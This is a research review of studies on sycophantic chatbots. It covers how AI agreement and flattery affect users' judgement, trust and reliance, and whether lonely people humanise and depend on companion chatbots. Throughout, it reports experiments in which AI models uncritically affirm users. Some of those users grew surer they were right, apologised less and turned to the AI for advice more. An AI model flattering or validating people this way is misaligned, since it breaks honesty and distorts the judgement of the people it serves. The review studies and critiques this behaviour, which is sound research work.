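The effects on people's judgement were smaller for real conflicts, perhaps because people had already made up their minds about them. The effects were still large given that they came from a single conversation. Approval also made participants less likely to apologise or admit fault in messages they wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received approval, 50% did so, compared with 75% of the others.

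People rated the quality of the approving replies 9% to 15% higher and trusted their source more. Many described the approving chatbot as objective or fair, although it only echoed their views. Sycophancy may work partly because a machine that always takes your side can sound like a neutral judge, whereas a friend who did the same would just sound loyal. In the experiment that varied the supposed author, approval had a stronger effect on people who thought the reply's author was more objective.

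Cheng and colleagues also tested whether agreement has a stronger effect when it seems to come from someone with a mind. In one experiment, half of the replies sounded like a close friend and half like a machine. The friendly tone made no detectable difference to people's judgement of the conflict or their wish to return. In another, participants who were told that a person had written the reply trusted it more and were more willing to return. But approval swayed their judgement no more than it swayed participants who thought an AI had written the reply.

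So agreement can apparently influence people who see little or no mind in a chatbot. If it also makes them rely on the chatbot, lonely people's tendency to anthropomorphise may matter less than the suspected chain assumes. But a friendly tone in one reply is a weak test of this compared with months of talking to a companion that has a name and a life story.

It is also unclear how much of the difference came from approval, because the comparison chatbot was so harsh. In a preprint of the same name, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that they told it to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Few people would want to return to a chatbot that had criticised them for eight rounds. The experiments had no neutral version, and the researchers found that people often took neutral replies as implicit approval.

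The paper's title refers to "dependence", but the evidence for this is mainly that people trusted the approving AI more and said they were more likely to use it again. People can trust a service and plan to use it again without depending on it. The ratings suggest that agreement could lead to reliance, but the experiments ended before anyone could return to the AI.

### What sycophantic AI provides

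Ibrahim and colleagues compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one, which makes it easier to isolate the effect of agreement. Both ran on GPT-4o, which tends to affirm users even when not instructed to, so the researchers added a second step to remove any leftover validation from the neutral AI's replies. They ran five studies with 3,075 people in the United States between January and April 2026.

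In the first study, 228 people described a personal situation they wanted advice on. Some rated how important it was to get various kinds of support from someone close to them, and others did the same for support from an AI. In the second study, 391 people discussed their situation with either the sycophantic or the neutral AI and rated the support they received. The table gives standardised effects (d).

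| Kind of support | How much more people valued it from someone close than from an AI | How much more the sycophantic AI gave than the neutral one |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional (understanding and care) | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Esteem (validation and recognition of strengths) | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Certainty (confidence about what to do) | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Information (practical advice and new perspectives) | −0.04 | 0.07 |

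The two effects for information could easily be due to chance. People mostly look to friends and family for understanding and validation, and the sycophantic AI gave them more of both. It did not seem to give them better advice. But nobody in the second study rated support from a friend, so the results don't show that the AI was as good as one.

In the third study, 592 people had the same kind of conversation, then thought about discussing the situation with a particular friend, partner or relative. Those who had talked to the sycophantic AI expected to need slightly more effort to make this person understand (d = 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the situation enough (d = 0.26).

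Critics of AI companions could see this as the beginning of displacement, since someone who feels that she has talked enough may not call her sister. It might also be harmless, because if she has already decided how to answer a difficult email, she and her sister can talk about something else. Ibrahim and colleagues measured only what participants expected, and did not follow up to see whether they had the conversation or how it went.

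### Three weeks of advice

For the fourth study, Ibrahim and colleagues recruited 1,364 people to match the US population in age, gender and ethnicity. They randomly assigned people to the sycophantic AI, the neutral AI, a "challenging" AI that questioned their views and offered counterarguments, or no AI. People in the three AI groups had four conversations a week for three weeks, on subjects such as relationships, careers and everyday habits. Each conversation lasted at least seven turns.

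Every week, people in the AI groups rated how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their AI and from close friends and family. On a 7-point scale, the gap between the two ratings was 0.37 points smaller in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group (d = 0.19). By the end, people in the sycophantic group were nearly as inclined to ask the AI as to ask someone close to them.

People seem to have sought advice more because of how the conversations felt than because they had become surer of their views. In the statistical analysis, feeling understood by the AI accounted for 59% of the difference in advice-seeking and finding the conversations helpful accounted for 48%, while increased certainty did not explain the difference. The two shares overlap because people who feel understood also tend to find a conversation helpful.

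The sycophantic group was also less satisfied with its interactions with other people, averaging 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group (d = 0.20). However, the two groups spent about the same amount of time with others, so sycophancy didn't appear to displace human contact within three weeks.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that sycophantic AI raises the standard by which people judge their friends. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by the AI. In the sycophantic group this gap narrowed to 0.13 points, and the narrowing statistically accounted for 41% of the effect on satisfaction.

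The explanation is plausible, but the analysis can't establish it, because the gap partly depends on how well people feel others understand them, and the satisfaction question measures something similar. Someone who had quarrelled with her family that week would probably rate both low. The groups did not differ detectably in how well they felt other people understood them, so most of the narrowing came from higher ratings of the AI.

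The researchers ran an additional experiment to test whether people were less satisfied because the AI had turned them against particular friends or relatives. In it, 1,099 people discussed a conflict with one of the AIs. After one conversation, those who used the sycophantic AI blamed the other person no more than those who used the neutral one, and were no worse at seeing the other person's point of view. Twelve conversations might have more effect than one, especially since the sycophantic AI's advice in the trial was less considerate of others and more focused on the user.

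### The challenging AI and no AI

People who used the sycophantic AI also felt more understood than those who used the challenging one, found the conversations more helpful, felt better afterwards and were more inclined to act on the AI's advice. They were more certain of their views than people who had used the challenging AI, but no more certain than people who had used the neutral one. This suggests that the challenging AI made people less sure, while the sycophantic AI did little to make them surer. The same may be true of the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, in which some of the difference in how strongly people felt they were in the right could have come from the criticism.

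Emotional well-being did not differ between the three AI groups. People in these groups may have had slightly better well-being than people who used no AI, but the evidence was only suggestive. The trial therefore does not support the idea that using a sycophantic chatbot for a few weeks makes people unhappy. It also found none of the wider benefits, such as more intellectual humility, that people tend to get from feeling understood by others.

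The group without AI is less useful for interpreting the main results because the researchers measured satisfaction and advice-seeking in weekly surveys, and this group filled in only the surveys at the beginning and end. The trial therefore doesn't show whether sycophantic AI made people less satisfied than they would have been without a chatbot. Perhaps the neutral AI instead made people more satisfied, for example by helping them see a friend's side of an argument.

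### Do these shifts amount to reliance?

The differences between the groups were small. For advice-seeking, d was 0.19, which means that a random member of the sycophantic group would lean more towards the AI for advice than a random member of the neutral group about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. Advice-seeking was the only one of the trial's four primary outcomes on which these two groups clearly differed. The difference in satisfaction is weaker evidence because the researchers treated that measure as exploratory, although they had planned it in advance.

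The trial measured how inclined people were to turn to the AI for advice. It could not measure how often they would have done so by choice, because they had to complete a fixed number of conversations and received a bonus for finishing. A better test would let people use the AI as much as they liked, or track who kept using it after the payments stopped.

The difference in advice-seeking between the groups appeared early and then persisted. If relying on the AI made people rely on it more, the difference should also have grown over time, so the pattern looks more like a first impression than a growing habit. Feeling understood did increase over the three weeks, and faster with the sycophantic AI. This increase is the trial's best evidence of a cumulative effect, and it might eventually affect how much people use a chatbot.

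The trial may understate the effect of real products, because the AI forgot everything after each conversation. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), researchers collected two weeks of real chats between 38 people and a chatbot that kept the whole history, an average of 90 messages per person. When they asked five models for personal advice, the models were often more agreeable if they had these histories. OpenAI has also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence that this happens in general.

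However, the participants discussed personal problems with an AI four times a week, while few people turn to one for support even once a week. Someone who asks ChatGPT about a quarrel twice a year would probably be affected much less.

The trial suggests that agreement makes people somewhat more willing to take their problems to an AI. Even a modest effect could matter, because 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week in April 2025, and a company can change how agreeable its model is for all of them at once. But the evidence falls well short of showing dependence, because the trial didn't test whether people would give anything up for the AI's company.

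### Choosing between three chatbots

In the fifth study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three AIs, without knowing which was which, and then picked the one they would most like to continue talking to. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic AI, well above the third expected by chance. Companies may therefore not solve much of the problem by offering people a choice.

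People who chose the agreeable AI were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that its advice was the most useful. Those who chose the challenging AI were more likely to call it the most objective. The researchers conclude that offering different personalities is unlikely to be enough, and that developers need to make the models themselves less sycophantic.

Almost half of the participants preferred one of the two AIs that did not take their side, and the test statistic implies a fairly even split between those two. Each conversation lasted only three turns, so the study measured first impressions, much like the user tests that misled OpenAI. After a month, people might tire of an AI that keeps agreeing with them, or they might trust a challenging one more once its advice has turned out well.

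### Which parts of sycophancy people like

Sycophancy also has several parts, and users like only some of them. Rehani and colleagues developed an eight-statement questionnaire to measure it when there is no correct answer, as in advice about a marriage. Across three studies, 877 people read conversations between a chatbot and a user and rated the chatbot. The researchers used the first study to narrow down the statements. In the other two, the ratings fell into three groups, and the table shows how strongly each group correlated with trust in the chatbot and willingness to use it.

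| Part of sycophancy | Example statement | Correlation with trust | Correlation with willingness to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | The chatbot supported the user's viewpoint | −0.01 and 0.02 | 0.01 and 0.07 |
| Obsequiousness | It showed excessive flattery | −0.26 and −0.34 | −0.18 and −0.23 |
| Excitement | It was enthusiastic about the conversation | 0.24 and 0.25 | 0.29 and 0.32 |

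Flattery put people off, while enthusiasm attracted them. This fits what happened with GPT-4o in April 2025, when its flattery may have become so obvious that users complained. If so, a chatbot that agrees with users more subtly could influence them more than one that flatters them openly.

Agreement made no difference to trust or willingness to use the chatbot, which is more surprising because people in the experiments by Cheng's and Ibrahim's teams preferred chatbots that agreed with them. This is most likely because participants in the questionnaire studies were reading other people's conversations. We may notice that a chatbot is being uncritical when it agrees with a stranger, but may just think it is right when it agrees with us. In two of the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people also read a reply instead of chatting, but they imagined that it was about them, which seems to have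 been enough to make agreement attractive.

Results from the questionnaire have not settled whether enthusiasm is part of sycophancy. Rehani and colleagues instructed some chatbots to challenge the user, and people rated these almost as enthusiastic as the sycophantic ones (3.5 against 3.9 out of 5 in the second study). So a chatbot can apparently show interest in someone's problem while disagreeing about what to do. However, people saw the more uncritical chatbots as more empathetic, which suggests that users may find it hard to tell understanding from agreement.

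Rehani and colleagues propose testing chatbots that are high in one part of sycophancy and low in the others. For example, researchers could give some people an enthusiastic chatbot that often disagrees and others a flat, formal one that always agrees, then see which chatbot people return to without being paid.

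## Whether lonely users humanise agreeable chatbots more and rely on them more

An agreeable chatbot might affect people who lack company more than others, or affect everyone about equally. To find out, researchers have to measure loneliness or the desire to connect before people start using a chatbot, then see who attributes a mind to it and who comes to rely on it. Guingrich and Graziano's trial with Replika comes closest, but it did not vary how much the chatbot agreed with people.

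### Three weeks with Replika

Guingrich and Graziano recruited 183 adults online and randomly assigned some to chat with Replika and others to play *New York Times* word games such as Wordle, for at least 10 minutes a day over 21 days. Participants uploaded screenshots as proof, and on average they did their task 6.6 days a week. The analysis covers the 155 people who finished, 78 with Replika and 77 with the games.

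Participants reported their loneliness and their desire to connect on day 1, before they knew which task they would get, so Replika can't have influenced these answers. On days 7, 14 and 21 they rated how humanlike Replika or the games seemed. The table shows the correlation between the day-1 answers and these ratings as Spearman's ρ, which is 1 if two measures rank people in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

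| Measured on day 1 | Day 7 | Day 14 | Day 21 | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (Replika group) | −0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Desire to connect (Replika group) | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Loneliness (games group) | −0.09 | −0.02 | 0.10 | −0.04 |
| Desire to connect (games group) | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

People who wanted company saw more of a mind in Replika, but lonelier people did not. In the games group, people who wanted company did not rate the games as more humanlike, which suggests that the Replika result wasn't simply due to such people giving everything high ratings.

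With 78 people, the margin of error for these correlations is about 0.2 either way, so the trial rules out a strong link between loneliness and anthropomorphism but not a weak one. Still, chance is unlikely to explain the difference between 0.03 and 0.40.

Guingrich and Graziano suggest that the loneliness scale doesn't fully capture people's motivation to engage with others. In an experiment they cite by Eyssel and Reich, people who wrote about a time they had felt lonely saw a robot as more human. Guingrich and Graziano think such tasks may make people want company more than they make them lonely. That would explain why briefly recalling loneliness could affect how human a robot seems, even though long-term loneliness doesn't. But Dang and Liu's participants in China, who also recalled feeling disconnected, saw no more of a mind in a robot than a control group did.

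People's existing attitudes to AI may matter more than either. In an exploratory analysis, Guingrich and Graziano used 29 variables from day 1 to predict how much people would anthropomorphise Replika. One method kept 20 variables and explained 75% of the variation, but a model with 20 predictors and 78 people will partly fit chance patterns in the sample. A stricter method kept six and explained 35%. The desire to connect remained in both models, but its coefficient was 0.42 in the first and only 0.03 in the second, where positive feelings about AI in one's own life had the largest coefficient (0.25).

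### Felt effects and measured effects

Participants also rated how harmful or helpful their task had been for their social interactions and for their relationships with family and friends. The scale ran from 1 (very harmful) to 7 (very helpful), with 4 as neutral. Guingrich and Graziano measured the size of the impact as the distance from 4, so ratings of 2 and 6 both count as an impact of 2.

People who saw more of a mind in Replika felt that it had affected their social lives more (ρ = 0.52), mostly for the better. The correlation between anthropomorphism and a positive impact rose from 0.61 on day 7 to 0.71 on day 21.

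But anthropomorphism did not predict people's scores on an 18-item scale of social health, with statements such as "I feel I belong in my community". The Replika group as a whole did not differ detectably from the games group in loneliness or social health. The benefits may have been real but too small or specific for the scale to pick up, or people who liked Replika may have given it too much credit.

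The groups did differ in their desire to connect. They started out about equal, but on day 7 the Replika group averaged 1.95 out of 5 and the games group 1.46, with a similar gap on day 14. By day 21 the difference was no longer clear. These early gaps count against the argument that companions reduce the desire for company. They also raise the possibility of a loop in which wanting company makes Replika seem more human and using Replika makes people want company more. But the statements participants rated don't specify whose company, so someone who agreed that she wanted someone to talk to may have been thinking of a friend or of Replika.

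### Why the mediation can't prove a causal path

In Guingrich and Graziano's mediation analysis, people who scored one point higher on the desire to connect scored 0.54 points higher on anthropomorphism. Each additional point of anthropomorphism was associated with 0.30 points more felt impact, on a scale from 0 to 3. This path accounts for 0.16 of the total association of 0.29 between the desire to connect and felt impact. A two-point difference in the desire to connect therefore predicts only about 0.32 points more felt impact through anthropomorphism. The remaining direct association was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

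The results from the games group are a reason to doubt the second step, from anthropomorphism to felt impact. In that group, a one-point increase in anthropomorphism went with a 0.31-point increase in felt impact, almost the same as the 0.30 with Replika. Seeing a mind in Wordle is unlikely to change anyone's friendships. More likely, some people give stronger answers than others to any question about what they have been using, which could also account for part of the association with Replika. The first step has better support, since the desire to connect predicted anthropomorphism only in the Replika group.

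The order of events is also uncertain, because people rated Replika's mind and its impact in the same surveys. Someone who felt that Replika had helped her make up with her brother might then have concluded that it understood her. Randomly assigning people to more and less humanlike versions of Replika would avoid this problem.

### Vulnerable users and habit

Guingrich and Graziano split the Replika group into more and less vulnerable users, based on loneliness, social health, self-esteem, neuroticism and number of mental health conditions. The 31 more vulnerable users did not report a larger social impact than the other 47. This does not rule out that loneliness matters more in combination with other problems, because a comparison of groups this size would often miss a difference smaller than about 0.65 standard deviations. It also measured the social impact users felt, not how much they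 relied on the chatbot.

Four weeks after the trial ended, 65 people from each group answered a follow-up survey. Of the Replika users, 14 (22%) had continued after the trial, compared with 40 of the game players (62%). At the time of the survey, six people were still using Replika and 26 were still playing the game.

So most people who used Replika at researchers' request did not make a habit of it. But critics of AI companions worry mainly about a minority of users, and six people are too few to show whether those who keep using Replika are lonelier, or see more of a mind in it, than those who stop.

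### Two surveys of human likeness and need

Surveys can reach more people who use chatbots by choice. *Perceived anthropomorphism of AI and belongingness need* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 473 college students, two-thirds of whom used AI every day, about the AI tool they used most. Students who saw their AI as more humanlike tended to have a stronger need to belong (r = 0.34), a correlation close to the one between the desire to connect and anthropomorphism in the Replika trial. They also tended to like their AI more and feel more supported by it.

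Tian and colleagues order these variables from human likeness, through liking and support, to the need to belong. Guingrich and Graziano put the wish for connection first. A survey taken at one point in time is consistent with either order, and both could be partly right. Tian and colleagues didn't measure loneliness or dependence, so their results support only the link between wanting acceptance and seeing AI as humanlike.

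Liu, Shih and colleagues (2026) measured both in *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*. Between February and April 2026, they surveyed 666 adults in China, recruited through online communities for users of AI companions. About a third used their chatbot mainly for role play or a virtual romance, and another third for psychological support or to confide in it.

The questionnaire included six statements on "problematic emotional dependence", covering failed attempts to use the chatbot less, irritability without it, and putting it ahead of real people. Other statements covered how humanlike the chatbot seemed and how well talking to it met people's needs to express themselves freely, feel connected and feel capable.

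People who saw their companion as more humanlike felt that it met their needs better (β = 0.57), and people who felt this way depended on it more (β = 0.32). Multiplying these gives an indirect association of 0.18. Perceived human likeness also had a direct association of 0.39 with dependence.

Lonelier users saw their companion as slightly more humanlike (r = 0.19). This is compatible with the Replika trial, because an association that small is within the trial's margin of error. Lonelier users were also slightly more dependent (r = 0.19), but this association almost disappeared once Liu and colleagues accounted for human likeness and need satisfaction.

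They then tested whether loneliness was a moderator, using an interaction term. This measures how much the association between need satisfaction and dependence changes as loneliness rises by one standard deviation. Across the whole sample it was 0.086. Among people one standard deviation less lonely than average, the association was about 0.23, and among people one standard deviation lonelier than average it was about 0.41. A companion that met people's needs therefore went with more dependence in lonelier users, but the interaction explained less than 1% of the variation in dependence. It also differed between platforms:

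| Users | People | Interaction (β) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 666 | 0.086 | 0.026 to 0.146 |
| The five named companion apps together | 583 | 0.057 | −0.007 to 0.121 |
| Maoxiang, a Chinese app | 114 | 0.173 | 0.039 to 0.307 |
| Character.AI | 95 | −0.085 | −0.265 to 0.096 |
| Other platforms | 83 | 0.373 | 0.192 to 0.553 |

Much of the overall result came from 83 people on a mixture of other platforms. If lonely people are especially at risk from AI companions, the interaction should be clear on the five apps made for companionship, and it wasn't. Liu and colleagues say it was absent there, but that claim is too strong, because the interval for those apps includes the estimate for the whole sample. The interaction could be real but small, or it could depend on something about those 83 people.

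Attachment anxiety gave nearly the same interaction as loneliness (0.084). This adds little independent support because the two overlapped considerably in this sample. It is also unclear whether a lack of company or a fear of losing people is what matters.

Another problem is that the questionnaire used some similar statements to measure human likeness and dependence. One statement about human likeness was that the chatbot could understand the user's emotions, and one about dependence was "I feel that my AI companion really understands me as a person". Answers to these are bound to correlate. When Liu and colleagues checked whether the statements about losing control and those about emotional attachment measured different things, the two sets correlated at 0.9998. Researchers therefore couldn't use the answers to distinguish people who feel understood by a chatbot from people who keep failing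 to give it up, although the two situations are very different.

### How loneliness and agreement might combine

Neither survey measured how agreeable people's chatbots were. Even if lonely people rely more on chatbots, and people in general rely more on agreeable ones, loneliness and agreeableness could combine to affect reliance in at least three ways.

**The effects of loneliness and chatbot agreeableness could add up.** Suppose people rate from 1 to 7 how likely they are to take a personal problem to a chatbot. Well-connected people average 3.0 with a neutral chatbot and 3.4 with an agreeable one, while lonely people average 3.5 and 3.9. Lonely people with agreeable chatbots would then rely on AI the most, even though agreeableness raises the average by 0.4 points in both groups.

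**People could take a chatbot's agreement as a sign that it has a mind and understands them.** For example, a woman might tell a chatbot that her mother was unfair to her, be told she has every right to be angry, and conclude that the chatbot understands what her mother is like. Lonely users may be quicker to draw this conclusion, and so be more likely to return.

**Agreement could matter more to lonely people even if they don't think the chatbot has a mind.** A compliment means more to someone who hasn't had one for months. In the example above, agreement might move lonely people from 3.5 to 4.5 without changing what they think the chatbot is.

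These explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Effect of agreement on reliance | Effect of agreement on seeing a mind |
|---|---|---|
| Effects add up | The same for lonely and other people | None needed |
| Agreement as a sign of mind | Larger in people who come to see more of a mind | Increases it, especially in people who want company |
| Agreement matters more to lonely people | Larger in lonely people | No larger in lonely people |

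A survey showing that lonely users of agreeable chatbots are the most reliant would fit all three.

Agreement may make people feel understood. In a three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, the sycophantic chatbot made people feel more understood than the neutral one did. But people can feel that a chatbot's replies fit their situation without believing it has a mind. To test whether people treat agreement as a sign of a mind, researchers would have to ask participants both whether they feel understood and whether they think the chatbot has a mind.

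Kirk and colleagues ran a month-long trial in which they varied how relationship-seeking a chatbot was. On 100-point scales, people who talked to the relationship-seeking versions felt 10 points more understood than people who talked to the relationship-avoiding ones. They also rated AI assistants in general 11 points higher on seeming conscious.

Agreement may have contributed to this, because making the model more relationship-seeking also made it more sycophantic. Its sycophancy score on standard tests rose from 36.9% at the most relationship-avoiding setting to 88.6% at the most relationship-seeking one, although the trial used a slightly narrower range. But the relationship-seeking versions also talked about feelings and experiences of their own, which is a more obvious reason to think that a chatbot is conscious, and the trial can't separate the effect of this talk from the effect of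 sycophancy.

In one of their experiments with imagined conflicts, Cheng and colleagues varied the AI's approval and its humanlike manner separately. Approval raised people's wish to return by 0.83 points when the reply sounded like a machine, but by only about 0.26 when it sounded friendly. It also raised their belief that the AI was honest and well-meaning by 0.61 points in the machine-like version and not at all in the friendly one. If approval and a humanlike manner strengthened each other, approval should have had a larger effect in the friendly version.

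This fits the idea that approval is more persuasive when it seems impartial. The confidence interval for the difference in users' wish to return only just excludes zero, so the result could easily fail to replicate. Still, it is evidence that a humanlike manner does not always make agreement more attractive.

### Who is more affected by agreement?

Cheng and colleagues also tested whether the effect of approval varied with participants' age, gender, ethnicity, five personality traits, attitudes to AI, familiarity with AI and use of it. They corrected for the number of tests by requiring stronger evidence for each result.

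The only result that survived came from the experiment with imagined conflicts, where approval did more to convince people that they were in the right if they had a more positive attitude to AI. For each extra point on the attitude scale, the effect of approval was 0.31 points larger. This did not replicate when people discussed conflicts from their own lives with a live chatbot.

Cheng and colleagues ran about 260 of these tests across the two experiments, judging by the size of the corrections. At the usual 5% threshold, about 13 should look significant by chance, and 12 did, so there is little sign that any of the traits they measured makes people more susceptible.

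The researchers conclude that anyone can be susceptible to sycophantic AI, not just vulnerable people. The average effects support the claim that ordinary users are susceptible, but they don't show whether lonely people are more susceptible than others. The traits studied did not include loneliness, attachment or the desire to connect. Neuroticism and extraversion are related to loneliness but can't stand in for it, since a sociable person can be lonely after moving to a new city.

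The experiments were also too small to detect modest differences between users. If approval raised the wish to return by 0.8 points in the lonelier half of participants and by 0.4 in the rest, the live experiment with 800 people would have missed this difference about 70% of the time, even with a perfect measure of loneliness.

Other trials offer only partial evidence on who is more affected:

- In Ibrahim and colleagues' third study, one conversation with the sycophantic AI changed how people felt about talking to someone close to them. The change was more pronounced when that person was a friend or relative than when it was a romantic partner. This concerns which relationship people had in mind, not how lonely they were.
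- Kirk and colleagues measured loneliness before and after their trial. Their main analysis treats it as something the chatbot might change, not as something that might make people more susceptible.
- According to Sasin, the loneliest people got the most relief in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments. This could make them more likely to return, but the experiments did not isolate agreement.

Ordinary users can shift towards AI. Shi and colleagues describe a trial in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day for 28 days. Among those assigned personal topics, the preference for discussing personal issues with an AI rose by 11.6% and the preference for discussing them with a human fell by 10.3%. Neither changed much among those assigned non-personal topics. What people talk about may therefore matter as well as who they are, and lonely people may have more personal conversations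 with chatbots. If so, a survey could find that lonely people rely on AI more even if each conversation affects them no more than it affects anyone else.

### The missing experiment

There seems to be no published experiment that has varied both disconnection and sycophancy. Researchers could run one by combining methods that they have already used separately:

1. Before anything else, measure lasting loneliness, the desire to connect, attachment anxiety and attitudes to AI. Recruit enough very lonely people to compare them with others.
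2. Randomly assign people to write about a time they felt excluded or about something neutral, such as their journey to work. Check that the first task makes them want company.
3. Have everyone discuss a personal problem with a chatbot. Randomly assign half to one that affirms their views and half to a neutral one with the same warmth.
4. Ask separately whether the chatbot understood the problem and whether it has thoughts or feelings.
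5. A week later, invite people to discuss another problem with the chatbot, with a person or with nobody, and pay them the same whatever they choose.

If agreement increased everyone's return visits by about the same amount, its effect would add to that of writing about exclusion. If the increase were larger among people who had written about exclusion, their answers about the chatbot's mind would help explain why.

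A third chatbot could test the role of understanding more directly by describing the user's situation and feelings accurately, then disagreeing about what to do. If people mainly want to be understood, they are likely to return to this chatbot nearly as often as to the agreeable one. If lonely people mainly want approval, they are likely to avoid it.

Writing about exclusion can't reproduce years of loneliness, and its effect would probably wear off within the hour. Researchers can't assign people to be lonely for years, so any comparison between very lonely people and others could also reflect depression, poverty or illness. Finding the same pattern in lonely people and in people who have just written about exclusion would be much more convincing than either result alone.

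The experiment would need about 3,500 participants, slightly more than the 3,075 in all five of Ibrahim and colleagues' main studies combined. That would give it an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.19 standard deviations between how agreement affects disconnected people and how it affects others. The sycophantic AI's effect on advice-seeking in Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial was the same size.

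## Whether companions raise or lower loneliness over weeks and months

A chatbot that cheers someone up every evening could still leave them lonelier after several months, and an experiment that ends after one conversation can't detect this. In the week-long study by De Freitas and colleagues, each conversation brought some relief, but most of it had gone by the next day. To study longer periods, some researchers have assigned people to use a chatbot for several weeks. Others have repeatedly surveyed people about their voluntary use, and one team paid people to stop using AI.

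### Four weeks of ChatGPT

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The team came from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to one of three kinds of conversation. Some people could choose any topic, some got a daily personal prompt, such as what they were most grateful for, and some got an impersonal one, such as how historical events had shaped modern technology. Shi and colleagues' finding that personal conversations shifted people's preferences towards AI comes from this trial.

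In the October 2025 revision of their paper, Fang and colleagues report that neither the kind of chatbot nor the kind of conversation significantly affected loneliness or how much people saw others. The original March 2025 version had reported some small differences. For example, people who used either of the two chatbot voices ended up slightly less lonely than people who typed, and people given personal prompts ended up slightly lonelier than people who could choose their topic.

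Those differences came from comparing people who had spent equal time with the chatbot, which can be misleading. People with the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day and people who typed averaged 4.4, so someone who spent six minutes a day was an ordinary user of the engaging voice but an unusually keen user of text. If keen users tend to be lonelier for some other reason, text will look worse than voice even if neither affects loneliness. Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but adjusting for time spent, which the assignment affected, can make them less comparable.

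Across all the groups, people became very slightly less lonely over the four weeks and spent very slightly less time with others. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes. The trial can show whether voice or topic matters, but because everyone used ChatGPT, it can't show whether people would have been more or less lonely without a chatbot. Guingrich and Graziano included a group that played word games instead of using a chatbot, and after three weeks their Replika users were no more or less lonely than that group.

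Fang and colleagues also found that people who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier, and saw less of other people, than those who had started out the same but spent less time with it. Average use was 5.3 minutes a day, barely above the minimum, but individual averages ranged from 1 minute to almost 28. The researchers did not assign people to different amounts of use, so this is only a correlation. Something else, such as a break-up during the trial, could have made some people both lonelier and keener to talk to ChatGPT. The association was also small, and loneliness at the start of the trial was a far better predictor of loneliness at the end.

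Few of the participants resembled the people critics worry about. Their average age was 40, more than half were married or in a relationship, and 72% had never used a companion chatbot. Chatting for five minutes a day about historical events is also very different from spending an evening with a virtual romantic partner.

### A chatbot, a stranger or a diary

*A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025) reports a pre-registered trial with 296 students in their first semester at university, when many have left their old friends behind and not yet made new ones. For two weeks, some students texted a randomly chosen fellow first-year every day, some texted a chatbot called Sam, and the rest wrote one sentence a day in a journal. They completed the UCLA Loneliness Scale before the trial and again on day 15.

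Sam, a chatbot running on GPT-4o mini, was a good test of the idea that people need to feel heard, because the researchers told it to listen actively, validate students' feelings and check in on them. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that students exchanged eight to ten messages a day whether they were texting Sam or another student.

404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a person, and by about 2% both among those who texted Sam, a chatbot, and among those who kept a journal. Students were in a less negative mood after talking to Sam than after journaling, but two weeks of these small improvements did not make them less lonely.

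This is compatible with the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, in which a companion reduced loneliness more than journaling did. De Freitas's team asked people how lonely they felt just after a conversation, while Li's team also asked at the end of the two weeks.

The students who texted a person did better even though Sam's messages showed more empathy than the students' messages did. But students showed far less empathy towards Sam than towards each other, and the researchers suggest that people may need to give support as well as receive it. With a chatbot, Li told UBC Psychology, "you never have the chance to give something back". If she is right, making companions more caring won't solve the problem.

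But the trial didn't test this explanation separately, and a fellow student differs from Sam in many other ways. She can invite you to a study group or introduce you to her flatmates. The pairs had also met briefly in the laboratory before they began texting, and Petrova reports that a third of the students in this group had exchanged contact details by the end. Some may have felt less lonely because they had made a friend. Researchers could test this by having people text a stranger they know they will never meet.

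The trial may also have missed a small effect from Sam. If the three groups were about equal in size, each had roughly 100 students, and a comparison between two groups of that size would often miss a difference smaller than about 0.3 standard deviations. Most of the students were not very lonely at the start, which left less room for improvement, though those who texted a person did improve from a similar starting point. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, notes that students have many chances to meet people, and that a companion might do more for someone isolated, such as an elderly person. There was also no sign in the trial that the chatbot made anyone lonelier.

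Some studies have found more lasting benefits. PsyPost describes a trial by Xinyuan Lu and Wan Guo in which students on a programme with Replika were less lonely than a control group after one, three and five months. This would be the best evidence that a companion can bring lasting relief, but the students probably knew which group was supposed to improve and may have answered accordingly. Li's students also knew whether they were talking to a chatbot, but her team had expected Sam to help about as much as a fellow student, so if the students had sensed this and answered to match, Sam should have looked better.

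ICT&Health's *Social chatbots can alleviate loneliness and social anxiety* (2025) describes a Korean study in which 176 people talked to a chatbot called Iruda 2.0 more than three times a week for four weeks. The researchers concluded that it relieved loneliness. But all the participants used the chatbot, so, as with the small fall in loneliness in the ChatGPT trial, we can't tell whether loneliness would have fallen without it.

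### A year of surveys

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn followed 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia with four surveys over 12 months, and 979 people answered all four. Participants decided for themselves whether to use chatbots.

Each survey asked how often people had used chatbots for social purposes over the previous four months, and how emotionally isolated they had felt in that time. Hedrih (2026) explains in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that social purposes included asking for advice on life decisions as well as looking for companionship. Someone who asked ChatGPT whether to accept a job would therefore count as a social user. In each survey, between 26% and 30% of participants reported some social use.

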